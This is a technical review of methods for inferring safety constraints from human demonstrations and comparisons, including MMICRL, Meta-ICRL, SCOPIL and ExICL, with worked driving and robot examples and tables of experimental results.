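Here is an invented case with three possible routes.

| Route | New reward | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 10 | −2 |
| Safe route that suits the new task | 6 | 1 |
| Safe route that suits the majority's goal | 0 | 3 |

The policy takes the unsafe shortcut if ω is below 0.57. It pursues the majority's goal and neglects the new task if ω is above 0.75. Only values in between give the right route, and someone who doesn't know which routes are unsafe has no obvious way to find those values.

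Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated robot environments. In the imbalanced version, one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, or 91% of the data with two groups and 77% with four. With ω = 0.1, the weighted sum led to many violations. With ω = 0.9, the robots were safe on every task but did well only on those that resembled the majority's goal.

### Combining skills instead of rewards

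To fix this, they leave the pooled score out of the new task and restrict the policy to behaviour that at least one demonstrator would approve of.

1. Collect the comparisons in sets, each from one person. A neural network reads a set of 16 comparisons and summarises what the person wants in a code of four numbers.
2. Train another network to predict the person's preferences from the code.
3. Train a policy that takes the code as an input and behaves as that person would like. Each code now selects a skill, such as moving north without entering a danger zone.
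4. For a new task, freeze the skills and train a second policy that picks a code at every step. It maximises only the new reward, with a penalty for codes unlike those from the crowd.

If everyone in the crowd dislikes unsafe actions, every skill and every sequence of skills should avoid them. Nobody has to choose an ω. The method requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is or what they wanted.

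The table gives averages over the six environments. A reward of 1 equals that of a method that knows the true safety costs, and a cost of 1 equals that of a policy trained on the new reward alone. Safe-VPL follows the steps above. Safe-CPL trains the skills directly from the comparisons, without using a learned reward.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety costs known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
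| New reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Separate comparisons on safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Weighted sum with ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills avoid nearly all the violations and give up 7 or 8% of the reward. Comparisons based only on safety do better still, so it is worth asking people about safety separately where possible. Results also vary by environment. In the Circle environment, the weighted sum earned a reward of 1.09 with no violations, compared with about 0.9 for the skills. In Reach, where the robot must get around randomly placed hazards, Safe-VPL had a cost of 0.17 and the weighted sum 0.10, though the weighted sum earned less reward.

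The tenfold imbalance affected the skills less than the weighted sum. Averaged over ten values of ω, the weighted sum's reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. For Safe-VPL, the reward fell from 0.94 to 0.92 and the cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03. The average over ω includes values that nobody would choose after seeing the results, so it makes the weighted sum look worse than it would be if well tuned. It may better reflect performance when the true costs are unknown and ω has to be guessed. Safe-CPL was similarly stable on average, but its cost in one environment rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

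The quality of the comparisons affected safety more than it affected task performance. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, the cost rose while the reward hardly changed. Using fewer comparisons per person also made the skills less safe. Lin and Brown suggest that a small set may contain mostly pairs of unsafe trips, so the network wrongly treats the less unsafe trip as something the person likes.

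A small test with text gave a similar result. The program had to choose between two answers to a request to talk about a kind of pet. The answers were about birds, dogs or cats, and some contained harmful statements. One simulated person supplied 80% of the comparisons and ranked the three animals in one order. Another supplied the remaining 20% and ranked them in reverse. Both always preferred a safe answer to a harmful one. The new tasks used rankings that neither person held, and their rewards did not account for harm.

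| Method | Reward | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| New reward alone | 0.95 | 24% |
| Weighted sum with ω = 0.25 | 0.94 | 22% |
| Skills | 0.75 | 0% |

Half of the test pairs contained a harmful answer. If that answer was about the preferred animal half of the time, a program that never chose it would lose the reward on a quarter of all pairs, so the reward of 0.75 is about the most that a safe program could earn. Lin and Brown report that the weighted sum with ω = 0.75 was safe but did much worse on the task than the skills. The test had only one request and three kinds of answer, and the program chose between ready-made answers instead of writing its own.

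All the preferences in these experiments came from formulas that included a shared safety term. Lin and Brown say it is still unknown whether real people's comparisons have such a component in common, and that a larger crowd is more likely to include people who break the rule.

The argument for combining skills also depends on the constraint being hard. Lin and Brown give a two-step example with a budget of 1, in which one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and the other incurs it at the second. Using either skill for both steps stays within the budget, even if the skill is chosen at random at the start. But a policy that switches after the first step can incur both costs, for a total of 2. Switching less often reduces this risk but makes the policy less flexible.

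If people share a cost function but tolerate different amounts of cost, the limit they all agree on is only as strict as the most tolerant person's. Someone who accepts a cost of up to 10 may prefer a trip with a cost of 8 to a safer one, while someone who accepts at most 2 would object. Both reject a trip only when its cost exceeds 10, so Lin and Brown define the shared constraint as a cost of at most 10.

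## Separate constraints for separate groups of demonstrators

If lorry drivers and car drivers obey different rules, each group needs its own constraint. When the records show which type of vehicle each person drove, an analyst can split the dataset and run an existing algorithm on each part. Without such records, the learner has to find the groups and their constraints together. Qiao and colleagues designed multi-modal inverse constrained reinforcement learning (MMICRL) to do this.

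### Earlier ways of grouping demonstrations

Methods for sorting unlabelled demonstrations predate most work on constraint inference. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) grouped trajectories by the goals behind them. Their algorithm uses expectation–maximisation, as MOCI does, but learns only a reward for each group and no constraints.

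Later methods make the policy itself depend on the group. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) gives the policy a code for the demonstrator's intention as an extra input. The policy should behave in many ways when the code is unknown and in one particular way when it is fixed. InfoGAIL (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) adds a classifier that predicts the code from each state and action, and rewards the policy for behaviour that makes the code easy to predict. *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) trains one network to summarise a demonstration as a code and another to reproduce the behaviour from that code.

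All these methods learn rewards or policies. A policy that imitates lorry drivers may keep the right distance, but it doesn't contain a separate distance rule that an engineer could apply to a new task. MMICRL also uses a code, and adds a permissibility function for each of the code's values.

### What MMICRL assumes

Each trajectory has a type code z, which the learner doesn't observe. All types share the same dynamics and reward, but each has its own cost function and budget. The model assumes that no two types have the same policy, because the learner couldn't distinguish types that behave identically.

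MMICRL assumes that all demonstrators share a reward and act close to optimally, so it attributes every difference in behavior between groups to different constraints. It has no step that tests whether this is true.

The policies should vary a lot between types and little within a type. Qiao and colleagues express this with entropy, which measures unpredictability. Their objective raises the entropy H(τ) of all types' trips taken together and lowers the entropy H(τ | z) of trips whose type is known. The two are related by

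H(τ) − H(τ | z) = H(z) + E[log p(z | τ)]

where p(z | τ) is the probability that trip τ came from type z. MMICRL treats all types as equally likely, which fixes H(z), so making the types more distinct means making each trip's type easier to guess.

Suppose one of two types always takes the left road and the other always takes the right. The combined trips have an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, and each type alone has an entropy of 0. This difference is the largest possible with two types, and anyone can tell the type from a single trip. If both types chose their road at random, the difference would be 0 and the road taken would give no information about the type. When Qiao and colleagues removed the within-type entropy from the objective in two tests, the method produced trajectories for only one type.

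### The MMICRL loop

Each round has five steps.

1. Run the current policy for each type and record the trajectories.
2. Train a density model p(s, a | z) on these trajectories. It estimates how often each type is in state s and takes action a.
3. Assign each demonstration to the type under which its steps are most probable, by choosing the z with the largest Σ log p(s, a | z).
4. Update each type's permissibility function φ(s, a | z), using only the demonstrations assigned to that type and the nominal trajectories from that type's policy.
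5. Update each type's policy to earn reward within its new constraint while remaining distinct from the other types' policies.

The density model predicts each step's measurements one at a time. For a car, it might predict the speed, then the gap given the speed, then the acceleration given both. Each prediction is a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the type.

Step 2 uses the policies' own trajectories because their codes are known, unlike those of the demonstrations, which have none. The sorting therefore depends on policies that are nearly random at the start. If the policy for code 1 happens to drift right, demonstrations that go right are assigned to code 1. The constraint for code 1 then permits the right-hand side, and the policy goes further right in the next round. This feedback can turn a small accidental difference into a clean separation, but it could also reinforce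 a bad separation.

Step 4 uses the same gradient as before, but separately for each type. In the bus-lane example, perfect sorting would make the lane's permissibility 1 for taxis and 0 for private cars, instead of 0.57 for everyone. If a random 10% of the trips in the private-car group came from taxis, it would be about 0.09 for that group. A modest number of random sorting errors would therefore leave most of the benefit intact.

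### Why it sorts whole trajectories

InfoGAIL's classifier infers a demonstrator's type from one state and action at a time. Qiao and colleagues point out that this is unreliable because different types can behave alike in some contexts or at particular moments. For example, a lorry and a car behave much the same in a traffic jam.

A whole trip can add up many weak clues. With equally likely types, Bayes' rule gives

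p(z | τ) = Π p(s, a | z) / Σ_z′ Π p(s, a | z′)

where each product is over the steps of the trip. Suppose there are two types and every step is 1.1 times as likely under the lorry type as under the car type. After one step, the probability of a lorry is 1.1 / 2.1, or 52%. It is 72% after 10 steps and 99% after 50, because 1.1⁵⁰ is about 117.

This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they aren't. A car that is 45 metres behind another is still about 45 metres behind a tenth of a second later, so the second measurement adds almost no information. If 50 steps contain only as much information as 5 independent ones, the correct probability is 62%. The assignment may still be right, since MMICRL only picks the more probable type. But an analyst who read 99% as the chance of a correct assignment would be far too confident.

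Qiao and colleagues also support their approach with the theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. This implies that types with different policies must differ somewhere in how often they visit states and take actions, but not that a pool can be split in only one way. For example, if half the trips go left at a single junction and half go right, the data could come from two types with fixed habits or from one type that chooses at random. Only behaviour elsewhere on the same trips could help to tell these cases apart.

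Grouping trips is also different from grouping people. In the bus-lane example, taxis make 60% of the trips but use the lane on only 10% of theirs. If they otherwise drive like private cars, the clearest split is between the 6% of trips that use the lane and the 94% that don't. A constraint fitted to the larger group would correctly describe the rule for private cars, even though taxis made 57% of that group's trips. Applying each group's rule to its members would then keep most taxis out of the lane.

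If the dataset includes drivers' names, a simple improvement would be to add up the evidence over all of a driver's trips and assign each driver, rather than each trip, to a group. A taxi driver with 50 recorded trips has only a 0.5% chance of never having used the lane. MMICRL doesn't do this, but the change would affect only step 3.

### Keeping the policies distinct

The simplest way to make the policies distinct is to add a bonus proportional to log p(z | τ) to the reward. Qiao and colleagues found that this penalizes trips with a low probability under their own type so heavily that the density estimates influence the policy more than the reward does. Multiplying probabilities over the steps makes the penalty larger. If each of 50 steps is twice as likely under the other type, log p(z | τ) is about −35, which would outweigh a trip reward of 10. The density estimates are also poor early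 in training.

MMICRL replaces the bonus with a contrastive term. From each of a type's trajectories, it selects the most characteristic step, the one whose log density under that type most exceeds the average under the other types. For lorries, this might be a moment at 80 km/h with a 45-metre gap. These steps form the type's probing set. A policy gets a bonus when its steps resemble its type's probing set more than the other sets. The densities are now used only to choose the probing sets, and their values no longer enter the reward.

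In one test, changing the number of probing steps made no visible difference below 10, but 30 gave noticeably better results.

The contrastive term may keep a prohibition out of the learned constraint. Suppose the bus lane is characteristic of taxis. The term then discourages the private-car policy from using the lane, even if the permissibility function φ still permits it. Neither the private-car demonstrations nor the nominal trajectories enter the lane, so the difference in visits is zero and φ doesn't fall. The policy obeys the prohibition, but an engineer who reused only φ could lose it. A low violation rate for MMICRL's own policies therefore doesn't show that its constraints would work without them.

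### Grid worlds with two or three types

Qiao and colleagues compared MMICRL with four alternatives. MMICRL-LD uses the log-probability bonus instead of the contrastive term. InfoGAIL-ICRL identifies types from single steps. The other two fit a single constraint to everyone. One uses the maximum-entropy method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021), and the other uses a plain classifier.

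The first tests used four 7-by-7 grids. Every type wanted the shortest route from start to finish, but each had to avoid different cells. Three grids had two types and the fourth had three. The table gives the violation rate for each type, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 | Grid 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single constraint, classifier | 66% / 33% | 0% / 49% | 33% / 67% | 67% / 33% / 100% |
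| Single constraint, maximum entropy | 30% / 33% | 35% / 8% | 33% / 25% | 100% / 0% / 100% |
| InfoGAIL-ICRL | 0% / 0% | 91% / 91% | 25% / 33% | 0% / 47% / 0% |
| MMICRL-LD | 20% / 40% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 33% | 67% / 0% / 14% |
| MMICRL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3% | 10% / 4% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

MMICRL reached the destination in every run, and no type broke its rule in more than 10% of runs. InfoGAIL-ICRL's perfect score on Grid 1 is misleading because its policies reached the destination in only 33% of runs for one type and in none for the other. On Grid 4, the single-constraint maximum-entropy method worked for one of the three types and failed completely for the other two.

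### Robots with opposite forbidden regions

The robot tests used two types of each robot with opposite forbidden regions. The limits were −3 and 3 for Half-Cheetah and Ant (as described earlier), −0.01 and 0.01 for Swimmer, and −0.1 and 0.1 for Walker. The table shows the violation rates, again averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single constraint, classifier | 100% / 67% | 33% / 67% | 62% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
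| Single constraint, maximum entropy | 100% / 50% | 0% / 67% | 79% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| InfoGAIL-ICRL | 25% / 93% | 34% / 37% | 73% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| MMICRL-LD | 33% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 34% | 52% / 50% |
| MMICRL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 55% / 28% | 31% / 25% |

MMICRL eliminated violations on Half-Cheetah and Ant. On Swimmer and Walker it had the lowest average violation rates of the five methods, but between a quarter and just over half of the runs still violated the constraints, which is too many for a safety limit. The rates may be high partly because the limits on these two robots are much closer to zero, so a small movement the wrong way can cause a violation.

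Grouping should have been fairly easy because one type moves forwards and the other backwards, whereas lorries and cars on a motorway go the same way and differ mainly in speed and distance. The violation rates also combine errors from sorting, fitting the constraints and training the policies, so we can't tell from the poor Swimmer and Walker results which part failed.

Three seeds are very few for this kind of comparison. The many baseline figures near 33% and 67% would make sense if one or two of the three training runs failed almost completely. On Half-Cheetah, a single bad run could therefore explain most of the gap between MMICRL-LD and MMICRL. A method that fails in a third of its training runs still has a 30% chance of completing three without a failure. More seeds would have required a lot of computing time, since each robot run took 24 to 48 hours.

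MMICRL had a lower violation rate than MMICRL-LD for 12 of the 17 types in the two tables, the same rate for 4 and a higher rate for 1. This pattern is more convincing than any single result. The contrastive term probably helps, although types in the same environment aren't independent tests.

### Scrambled labels and motorway traffic

Qiao and colleagues tested whether MMICRL can recover from early mistakes by giving 20% of the demonstrations wrong labels in the first round. The method still learned the different constraints, and the early errors had little effect on the final results.

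This is less demanding than it may seem, because the sorting step reassigns every demonstration in each round. The wrong labels last only one round and can do lasting harm only through the constraints and policies trained on them. The errors were also random, whereas a density model that puts cautious car drivers with the lorries because they drive alike will probably do the same in the next round.

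The most realistic test used the German motorway recordings, with 20-metre and 40-metre drivers as the two types. Across four settings, the policies for the 20-metre type always stayed more than 20 metres away. Those for the 40-metre type mostly stayed more than 40 metres away, which is not enough if 40 metres is meant as a hard limit. Qiao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

The test deliberately gave the two types of driver different distance rules. In ordinary driving, someone with a 20-metre limit may travel on an empty road and never come within 40 metres of anyone. That trip fits both rules, so even a perfect sorting method couldn't tell which rule the driver was following.

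### When different behaviour doesn't mean different rules

MMICRL explains differences between groups by different constraints, which can be wrong when the groups differ in skill. Suppose that half of the trips are by novices who never overtake and half are by experts who overtake on 30% of their trips, as an unconstrained driver would. Both groups are allowed to overtake. A single permissibility function would give overtaking a value of 0.41, which wrongly treats it as partly prohibited. After a perfect split into novices and experts, the value is 1 for the experts, which is correct, but 0 for the novices, which wrongly treats overtaking as completely prohibited.

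As with driver Q earlier, a ban on overtaking could produce the same data. If the drivers who never overtake were lorry drivers under such a ban, the split would give the right constraints for both groups.

Differences in goals cause the same kind of error, because MMICRL would infer from a sightseer's detour that the fast road is forbidden. MOCI makes the opposite assumption, that goals differ and the constraint is shared, so the two methods can find the same two groups but attribute the difference between them to incompatible causes.

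People may also have different habits even when they share the same skill, goal and rule. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) used a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole without crossing a forbidden circle. In one version, the demonstrations include two trajectories from each starting point, one passing to the left of the circle and one to the right. A method that looks for two groups of demonstrators could easily separate the trajectories by side. It might then learn a constraint for each group that forbids both the circle and the other group's route, although that route is allowed. If something later blocked the left side, a policy that followed the constraint learned from the left-hand trajectories would have no permitted route to the hole.

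Papadopoulos and Vouros avoid grouping. Their method, SCOPIL, maximises reward while limiting how far the policy departs from the demonstrated actions. With demonstrations on both sides of the circle, it averaged 0.025 violations per game. In a simpler version of the game, SCOPIL averaged 0.09 violations, compared with 1.54 for a standard method with a learned constraint and 1.99 for a policy trained on reward alone. The standard method crossed the circle slightly more often than the reward-only policy. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute this to its classifier, which leads the policy to interpolate between the two routes around the circle. However, SCOPIL doesn't produce a constraint that can be reused in other tasks.

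One way to tell a habit from a constraint is to check what each group would gain if it were allowed to act like the other. If the two ways round the circle are equally fast, people who pass on the left would gain nothing from permission to pass on the right. A lorry driver who keeps 40 metres away would save time with a 20-metre limit, so a rule could explain the longer distance. As with the two bridges, giving up reward is the evidence for a constraint. But a novice who never overtakes also gives up reward, so this check can't tell a constraint from a lack of skill.

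### Choosing the number of types

MMICRL needs the number of types in advance. Qiao and colleagues tested wrong choices on the grids.

| True types | Types assumed | Violation rate | Reward before any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 0.70 |

When the number of types was set too low, the method learned the wrong constraint for one group, and repeating the experiment didn't help. The method still worked with one type too many. Qiao and colleagues therefore treat the number of types as an upper bound, so it seems better to set it slightly too high than too low.

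When data are scarce, however, using too many groups can create false rules, because the method may treat a road as prohibited if no trip in a group uses it. Suppose that 60 trips come from a single type of demonstrator and each trip has a 5% chance of using a permitted side road. The chance that none of the 60 trips uses it is about 5%. If the method divides the trips at random into three groups of 20, each group has a 36% chance of missing the road, and the chance that at least one group misses it is 74%.

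*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) groups demonstrations and learns a reward for each group without fixing the number of groups in advance. Such methods usually give each trajectory some chance of starting a new group. A setting controls how readily this happens, so the user still influences the number of groups indirectly. The approach doesn't ensure that the groups it finds have different constraints.

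Sometimes there is no correct number of groups. Suppose drivers' minimum distances are spread evenly between 20 and 40 metres, and we split the drivers into two groups at 30 metres. Each group's hard constraint is only as strict as its least strict member, so the learned limits are 20 and 30 metres. A driver who never goes below 29 metres gets a limit of 20. With K equal groups, the learned limits are too lax by 10/K metres on average, which is 10 metres for one group, 5 for two and 2.5 for four. Adding groups always reduces this error, but leaves each group with fewer trips to learn from.

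### When one group is small

MMICRL's assumption that all types are equally likely affects small groups most. Suppose a dataset has 950 car trips and 50 lorry trips, and 5% of the car trips look more like lorry trips. About 48 car trips then join the lorry group and make up nearly half of it. Many of them may obey the lorry rule, since they are probably slow and cautious. But if even one trip includes a moment 30 metres behind another vehicle, a strict forbidden set can no longer rule out that distance for lorries.

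Estimating the mixture shares, as MOCI does, would reduce this contamination. With shares of 95% for cars and 5% for lorries, a trip would join the lorry group only if it were at least 19 times as likely under the lorry type as under the car type. Fewer car trips would join the lorry group, but some lorry trips would be grouped with the cars.

Equal treatment also helps small groups. Before each constraint update, MMICRL chooses a type at random, with equal chances, and then chooses a demonstration from that type. The lorry constraint therefore gets about as many updates as the car constraint, even though there are far fewer lorry trips. But if the sorting were perfect, each lorry trip would be used 19 times as often as each car trip, so the lorry constraint could overfit a few unusual journeys.

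### A shared starting point

Groups that follow different rules may still share many constraints. Lorry drivers and car drivers both avoid the verge, for example, and a method that learns each group's constraints separately has to learn this twice. *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) proposes a method, here called Meta-ICRL, that learns a common starting point from many tasks and then adapts it to a new task with a few demonstrations. Each task has its own reward, cost function and budget, but all tasks have the same dynamics.

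Meta-ICRL adapts the reward by taking one gradient step from its starting point. For the cost function, it minimises

G(η) + (λ/2) ‖η − ω‖²

where η stands for the parameters of the task's cost function, ω for the shared starting point, and G for how badly η explains the task's demonstrations. The number λ controls how strongly the starting point pulls. If λ is very large, every task ends up with practically the same cost function. If it is zero, the starting point has no pull and each task has its own.

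Here is a simplified case with a single parameter, the minimum distance. The shared starting point is 25 metres, the lorry demonstrations alone suggest 40, and G is a parabola with a curvature of 1. The adapted limit is then

(40 + 25λ) / (1 + λ)

This gives 38.6 metres with λ = 0.1, 31 metres with λ = 1.5 and 26.4 metres with λ = 10. A strong pull protects a small group from overfitting, but here it also weakens a strict rule that the group really follows. Because G averages over demonstrations instead of summing them, collecting more lorry trips doesn't reduce the pull, and someone would have to lower λ instead.

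Liu and Zhu prove that their algorithm converges if λ is larger than a bound on the curvature of G. In the one-parameter case, λ would have to exceed 1, so the adapted limit would always be closer to the shared 25 metres than to the lorries' 40. A smaller λ may still work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

During training, the algorithm adapts the starting point to each of several tasks using a small set of demonstrations, tests the adapted version on a larger set, and moves the starting point in the direction that would have improved the test results. It therefore searches for a starting point from which adaptation works well, not just an average of the tasks.

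Liu and Zhu tested this with a real drone that had to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. They used 50 training tasks and 10 new ones, with different destinations and obstacles, and provided one demonstration for each new task. They also tested three simulated robots. The first row of the table gives successes, and the other rows give the rate of constraint violations.

| Test | Meta-ICRL | New task's data only | Pre-training on all tasks pooled | Shared starting point for the reward only |
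|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, success | 96% | 62% | 71% | 45% |
| Drone, collisions | 2% | 16% | 11% | 33% |
| Swimmer | 4% | 22% | 16% | 35% |
| Half-Cheetah | 3% | 28% | 20% | 31% |
| Walker | 0% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

Pooling the training tasks worked better than using only the new task's data, but preparing for adaptation helped much more. The method in the last column learns only a reward, so its results show what happens without a learned constraint. The Swimmer and Walker results aren't comparable with MMICRL's because the tasks and constraints were different.

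The guarantee for a new task depends on how much its behaviour differs from that of the training tasks. Liu and Zhu measure the distance between two tasks by adding up the differences in how often their experts visit each state and action, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The bound on the error grows with the average distance to the training tasks and with the distance to their combined behaviour. Both distances are 0 if all the training tasks are exactly like the new one, and 1 if half are exactly like it and the other half have no behaviour in common with it. In theory, a very varied set of training tasks therefore weakens the guarantee even when it contains a perfect match.

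Meta-ICRL requires demonstrations already sorted by task, and plenty of them for each training task. It suits a company that knows which of its vehicles are lorries but has few trips for a new type of lorry. One could use MMICRL to find the groups and then adapt a shared starting point to each, but sorting errors would carry over into the adapted constraints, and neither paper tests this combination.

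Grouping may be unnecessary if the aim is to understand one known individual. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers the constraints of a robot's partner from one to eight demonstrations of the two working together. In a test with two mobile robot arms, the error (the share of constraint entries the method got wrong) fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight. The method also takes into account how the other agent responds to the constrained partner, which roughly halved the error with two fixed arms.

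MMICRL does not model interactions between demonstrators, which Qiao and colleagues list as a limitation. On a motorway, the gap between a car and the lorry ahead depends on both drivers. If a car repeatedly drops back after a lorry pulls in ahead of it, the long gaps may reflect the lorry driver's behaviour more than the car driver's, but MMICRL would treat them as evidence of the car driver's rule.

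## Choosing which constraint to use and testing it

An analyst who infers constraints from recorded trips may end up with one for lorries, another for cars, and several variants of each that fit the trips about equally well. The analyst then has to choose one for the vehicle they want to deploy.

### Four ways to settle on one constraint

For hard constraints, the strictest combination forbids everything that any group's constraint forbids, while the loosest forbids only what all of them forbid. The analyst could also use the constraint for the new system's own type, or a weighted compromise. If 60% of the drivers keep a minimum gap of 20 metres and 40% keep one of 40 metres, a compromise might be a minimum gap of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28 metres.

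| Option | What it assumes | Whom it fails | When it leaves no workable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest combination | Every group's prohibitions are real and worth the lost return | Groups with a laxer rule, who lose behaviour that is allowed for them | When the rules together close every route |
| Loosest combination | Anything that one group may do is acceptable for all | Groups with a stricter rule, and the people whom that rule protects | Only if the new system can't do what any of the groups did |
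| Constraint of the system's own type | The type is known, and its trips are numerous and correctly sorted | Systems and users that fit none of the types | When the new system is less capable than its type, or starts somewhere its type never goes |
| Weighted compromise | A point halfway between two rules makes sense | Possibly every group | When rules that work separately cancel each other out |

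Suppose a town has three bridges and three groups of drivers, each allowed to use only one bridge, a different one for each group. The strictest combination of their rules closes all three bridges. A majority vote does too, because two of the three groups forbid each bridge. This compromise therefore stops everyone from crossing, even though each group could cross under its own rules.

The strictest combination also forbids everything that any one constraint forbids by mistake. If each fitted constraint wrongly forbids a random 5% of the free cells on a map, combining four of them wrongly forbids 19%, and combining ten wrongly forbids 40%.

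The loosest combination can allow trips that no group would accept. For example, lorries might be limited to 80 km/h but allowed in a lorry lane, while cars may drive at 120 km/h but must stay out of that lane. The loosest combination would allow a vehicle to drive at 120 on the open road, then slow to 80 and enter the lorry lane. Each step is allowed for at least one group, but the whole trip breaks the rules of both.

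Using the constraint for the system's own type avoids these problems and is probably the best default when the type is clear. But a new delivery van that is heavier than a car and lighter than a lorry may not match any type in the dataset. To choose a constraint for it, the analyst has to know why the other vehicles' rules differ.

### Differences with a reason and differences of opinion

A loaded lorry needs a longer gap to the vehicle ahead than a car does because it takes longer to stop, so a car driver who moved to a lorry would probably keep a longer gap too. Two passengers in the same car may also want different gaps, but their difference of opinion would remain if they swapped seats. Records of the same people in different vehicles can therefore help to show whether a difference in gaps comes from the vehicle or from the person's opinion.

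Anwar and colleagues justify moving a learned constraint from one robot to another by noting that all vehicles must obey the same speed limit. This works for rules that are the same for everyone, but the learned form of even a shared rule depends on the vehicle, as with the braking distances discussed earlier. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* with two simulated vehicles that steered around the same round obstacle. For both vehicles, the learned forbidden region resembled the region from which a crash was unavoidable, and it was larger for the less agile vehicle.

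The direction of the transfer matters. At 100 km/h, the car in the earlier example needs 48 metres to stop in front of a wall and the lorry needs 77. A car that has to obey the constraint learned from lorries must brake 29 metres earlier than necessary. If it starts 60 metres from the wall at that speed, it is already in a forbidden state, so no policy satisfies the constraint even though the car could stop.

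When the lorry uses the constraint learned from the car, the result depends on how the constraint is applied. A safety filter that checks only the current state would react too late, as in the earlier example. A planner that knows the lorry's brakes and applies the constraint to the whole trip would do better, because the lorry must start braking at 77 metres to stay out of the car's forbidden states until it stops. Qadri and colleagues expect such transfers to make the less agile vehicle too cautious unless the demonstrator's vehicle could stop or swerve almost instantly, but in this example the lorry is not too cautious.

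Qadri and colleagues also suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only what all of them forbid. This is the loosest way to combine the constraints, and it is well justified here because the vehicles share one rule against hitting the wall, and any extra states the lorry must avoid are due to its brakes. Each vehicle then has to account for its own braking when it plans. They didn't test the idea. The overlap can be no smaller than the forbidden set of the most agile vehicle in the data. With a car and a lorry, it still forbids being within 48 metres of the wall at 100 km/h. Adding a motorcycle that brakes at 10 m/s² would reduce this distance to 39 metres.

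The same combination would be a mistake for taxis and private cars, because a taxi's right to use the bus lane doesn't depend on its brakes.

Data can't settle a disagreement about which constraint to use. If 60% of passengers accept a gap of 20 metres and 40% want 40 metres, more trips will measure those shares more precisely, and a simulator can estimate how many minutes the longer gap adds, but neither number determines which gap the car should keep. A regulator could set the gap, or the passenger could choose it before each trip. However, the people in the car in front are also at risk, and the dataset may contain nothing about what gap they would accept.

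### Several guesses at the same rule

Candidates can also differ because the demonstrations don't determine the rule, even if everyone follows the same one. The weights are then easier to interpret, as the probability that each candidate is the true rule. Suppose a minimum gap of 20 metres has a weight of 60% and a minimum of 40 metres has 40%. If these are probabilities for a single unknown rule, keeping a 30-metre gap has a 40% chance of breaking it, and new evidence could raise or lower that figure. If they are the shares of drivers who follow each rule, a 30-metre gap certainly breaks the 40-metre rule and satisfies the 20-metre one, and seeing more of the same drivers wouldn't change this.

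*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses weights as probabilities. The method finds all the constraint parameters that are consistent with the demonstrations and plans a route with the fewest expected violations. As the robot moves and detects which places are blocked, it updates the probabilities and plans again. This works for obstacles but not for a passenger's standards, because sensors can't detect them.

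*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) checks whether a place is guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe, without using weights. A planner first looks for a route within the guaranteed safe region. If that region contains no route, the planner can still avoid every place that is guaranteed unsafe, but the resulting route may not be safe. For candidates that fit the same data, this amounts to trying the strictest combination first and falling back on the loosest.

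### Exploratory constraint learning

An analyst needs several candidate constraints to compare, but most algorithms return only one, and running them again may give something similar. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ExICL to return a varied set from which a practitioner can choose.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to check a candidate constraint, because the usual loop trains a policy for each one. ExICL instead trains a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing random noise, on recordings of experts and non-experts. To check a candidate, it steers the noise removal towards trajectories with high reward and little violation of that constraint. If the result matches an expert's trajectory, the method adds the candidate to the set. Otherwise, it adjusts the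 permissibility function using the familiar difference between demonstrated and generated trajectories, then tries again.

After each success, the search continues with an extra term in the objective. This term rewards permissibility values that differ from those of the constraints already found, and pulls the values towards 1 so that the new constraint doesn't forbid more than it needs to. Repeating the search with the term made stronger or weaker gives more candidates.

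In three simulated mazes, ExICL's policies earned an average reward of 1.00 with average costs of at most 0.01. Plain cloning had costs between 1.15 and 3.29. On a Half-Cheetah that had to avoid running backwards, ExICL earned 5,298 with no measurable cost, while the best-paid alternative earned 3,829 at a cost of 0.30. (Zhao and colleagues adapted the robot figures for the other methods from an earlier paper.)

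The maze results come from the candidate found under the strongest version of the extra term, so they show that the set contained a good constraint but not that a practitioner would have picked it. The candidates in the set assigned a wider range of costs to rule-breaking trajectories than candidates obtained by adding noise to a constraint or restarting the search at random. This range is an imperfect measure of variety. The cost is −log φ, so permissibility values of 0.1 and 0.01 give costs of 2.3 and 4.6, even though both practically forbid the action. On the robots, different candidates also led to visibly different movements, which is better evidence that the choice matters.

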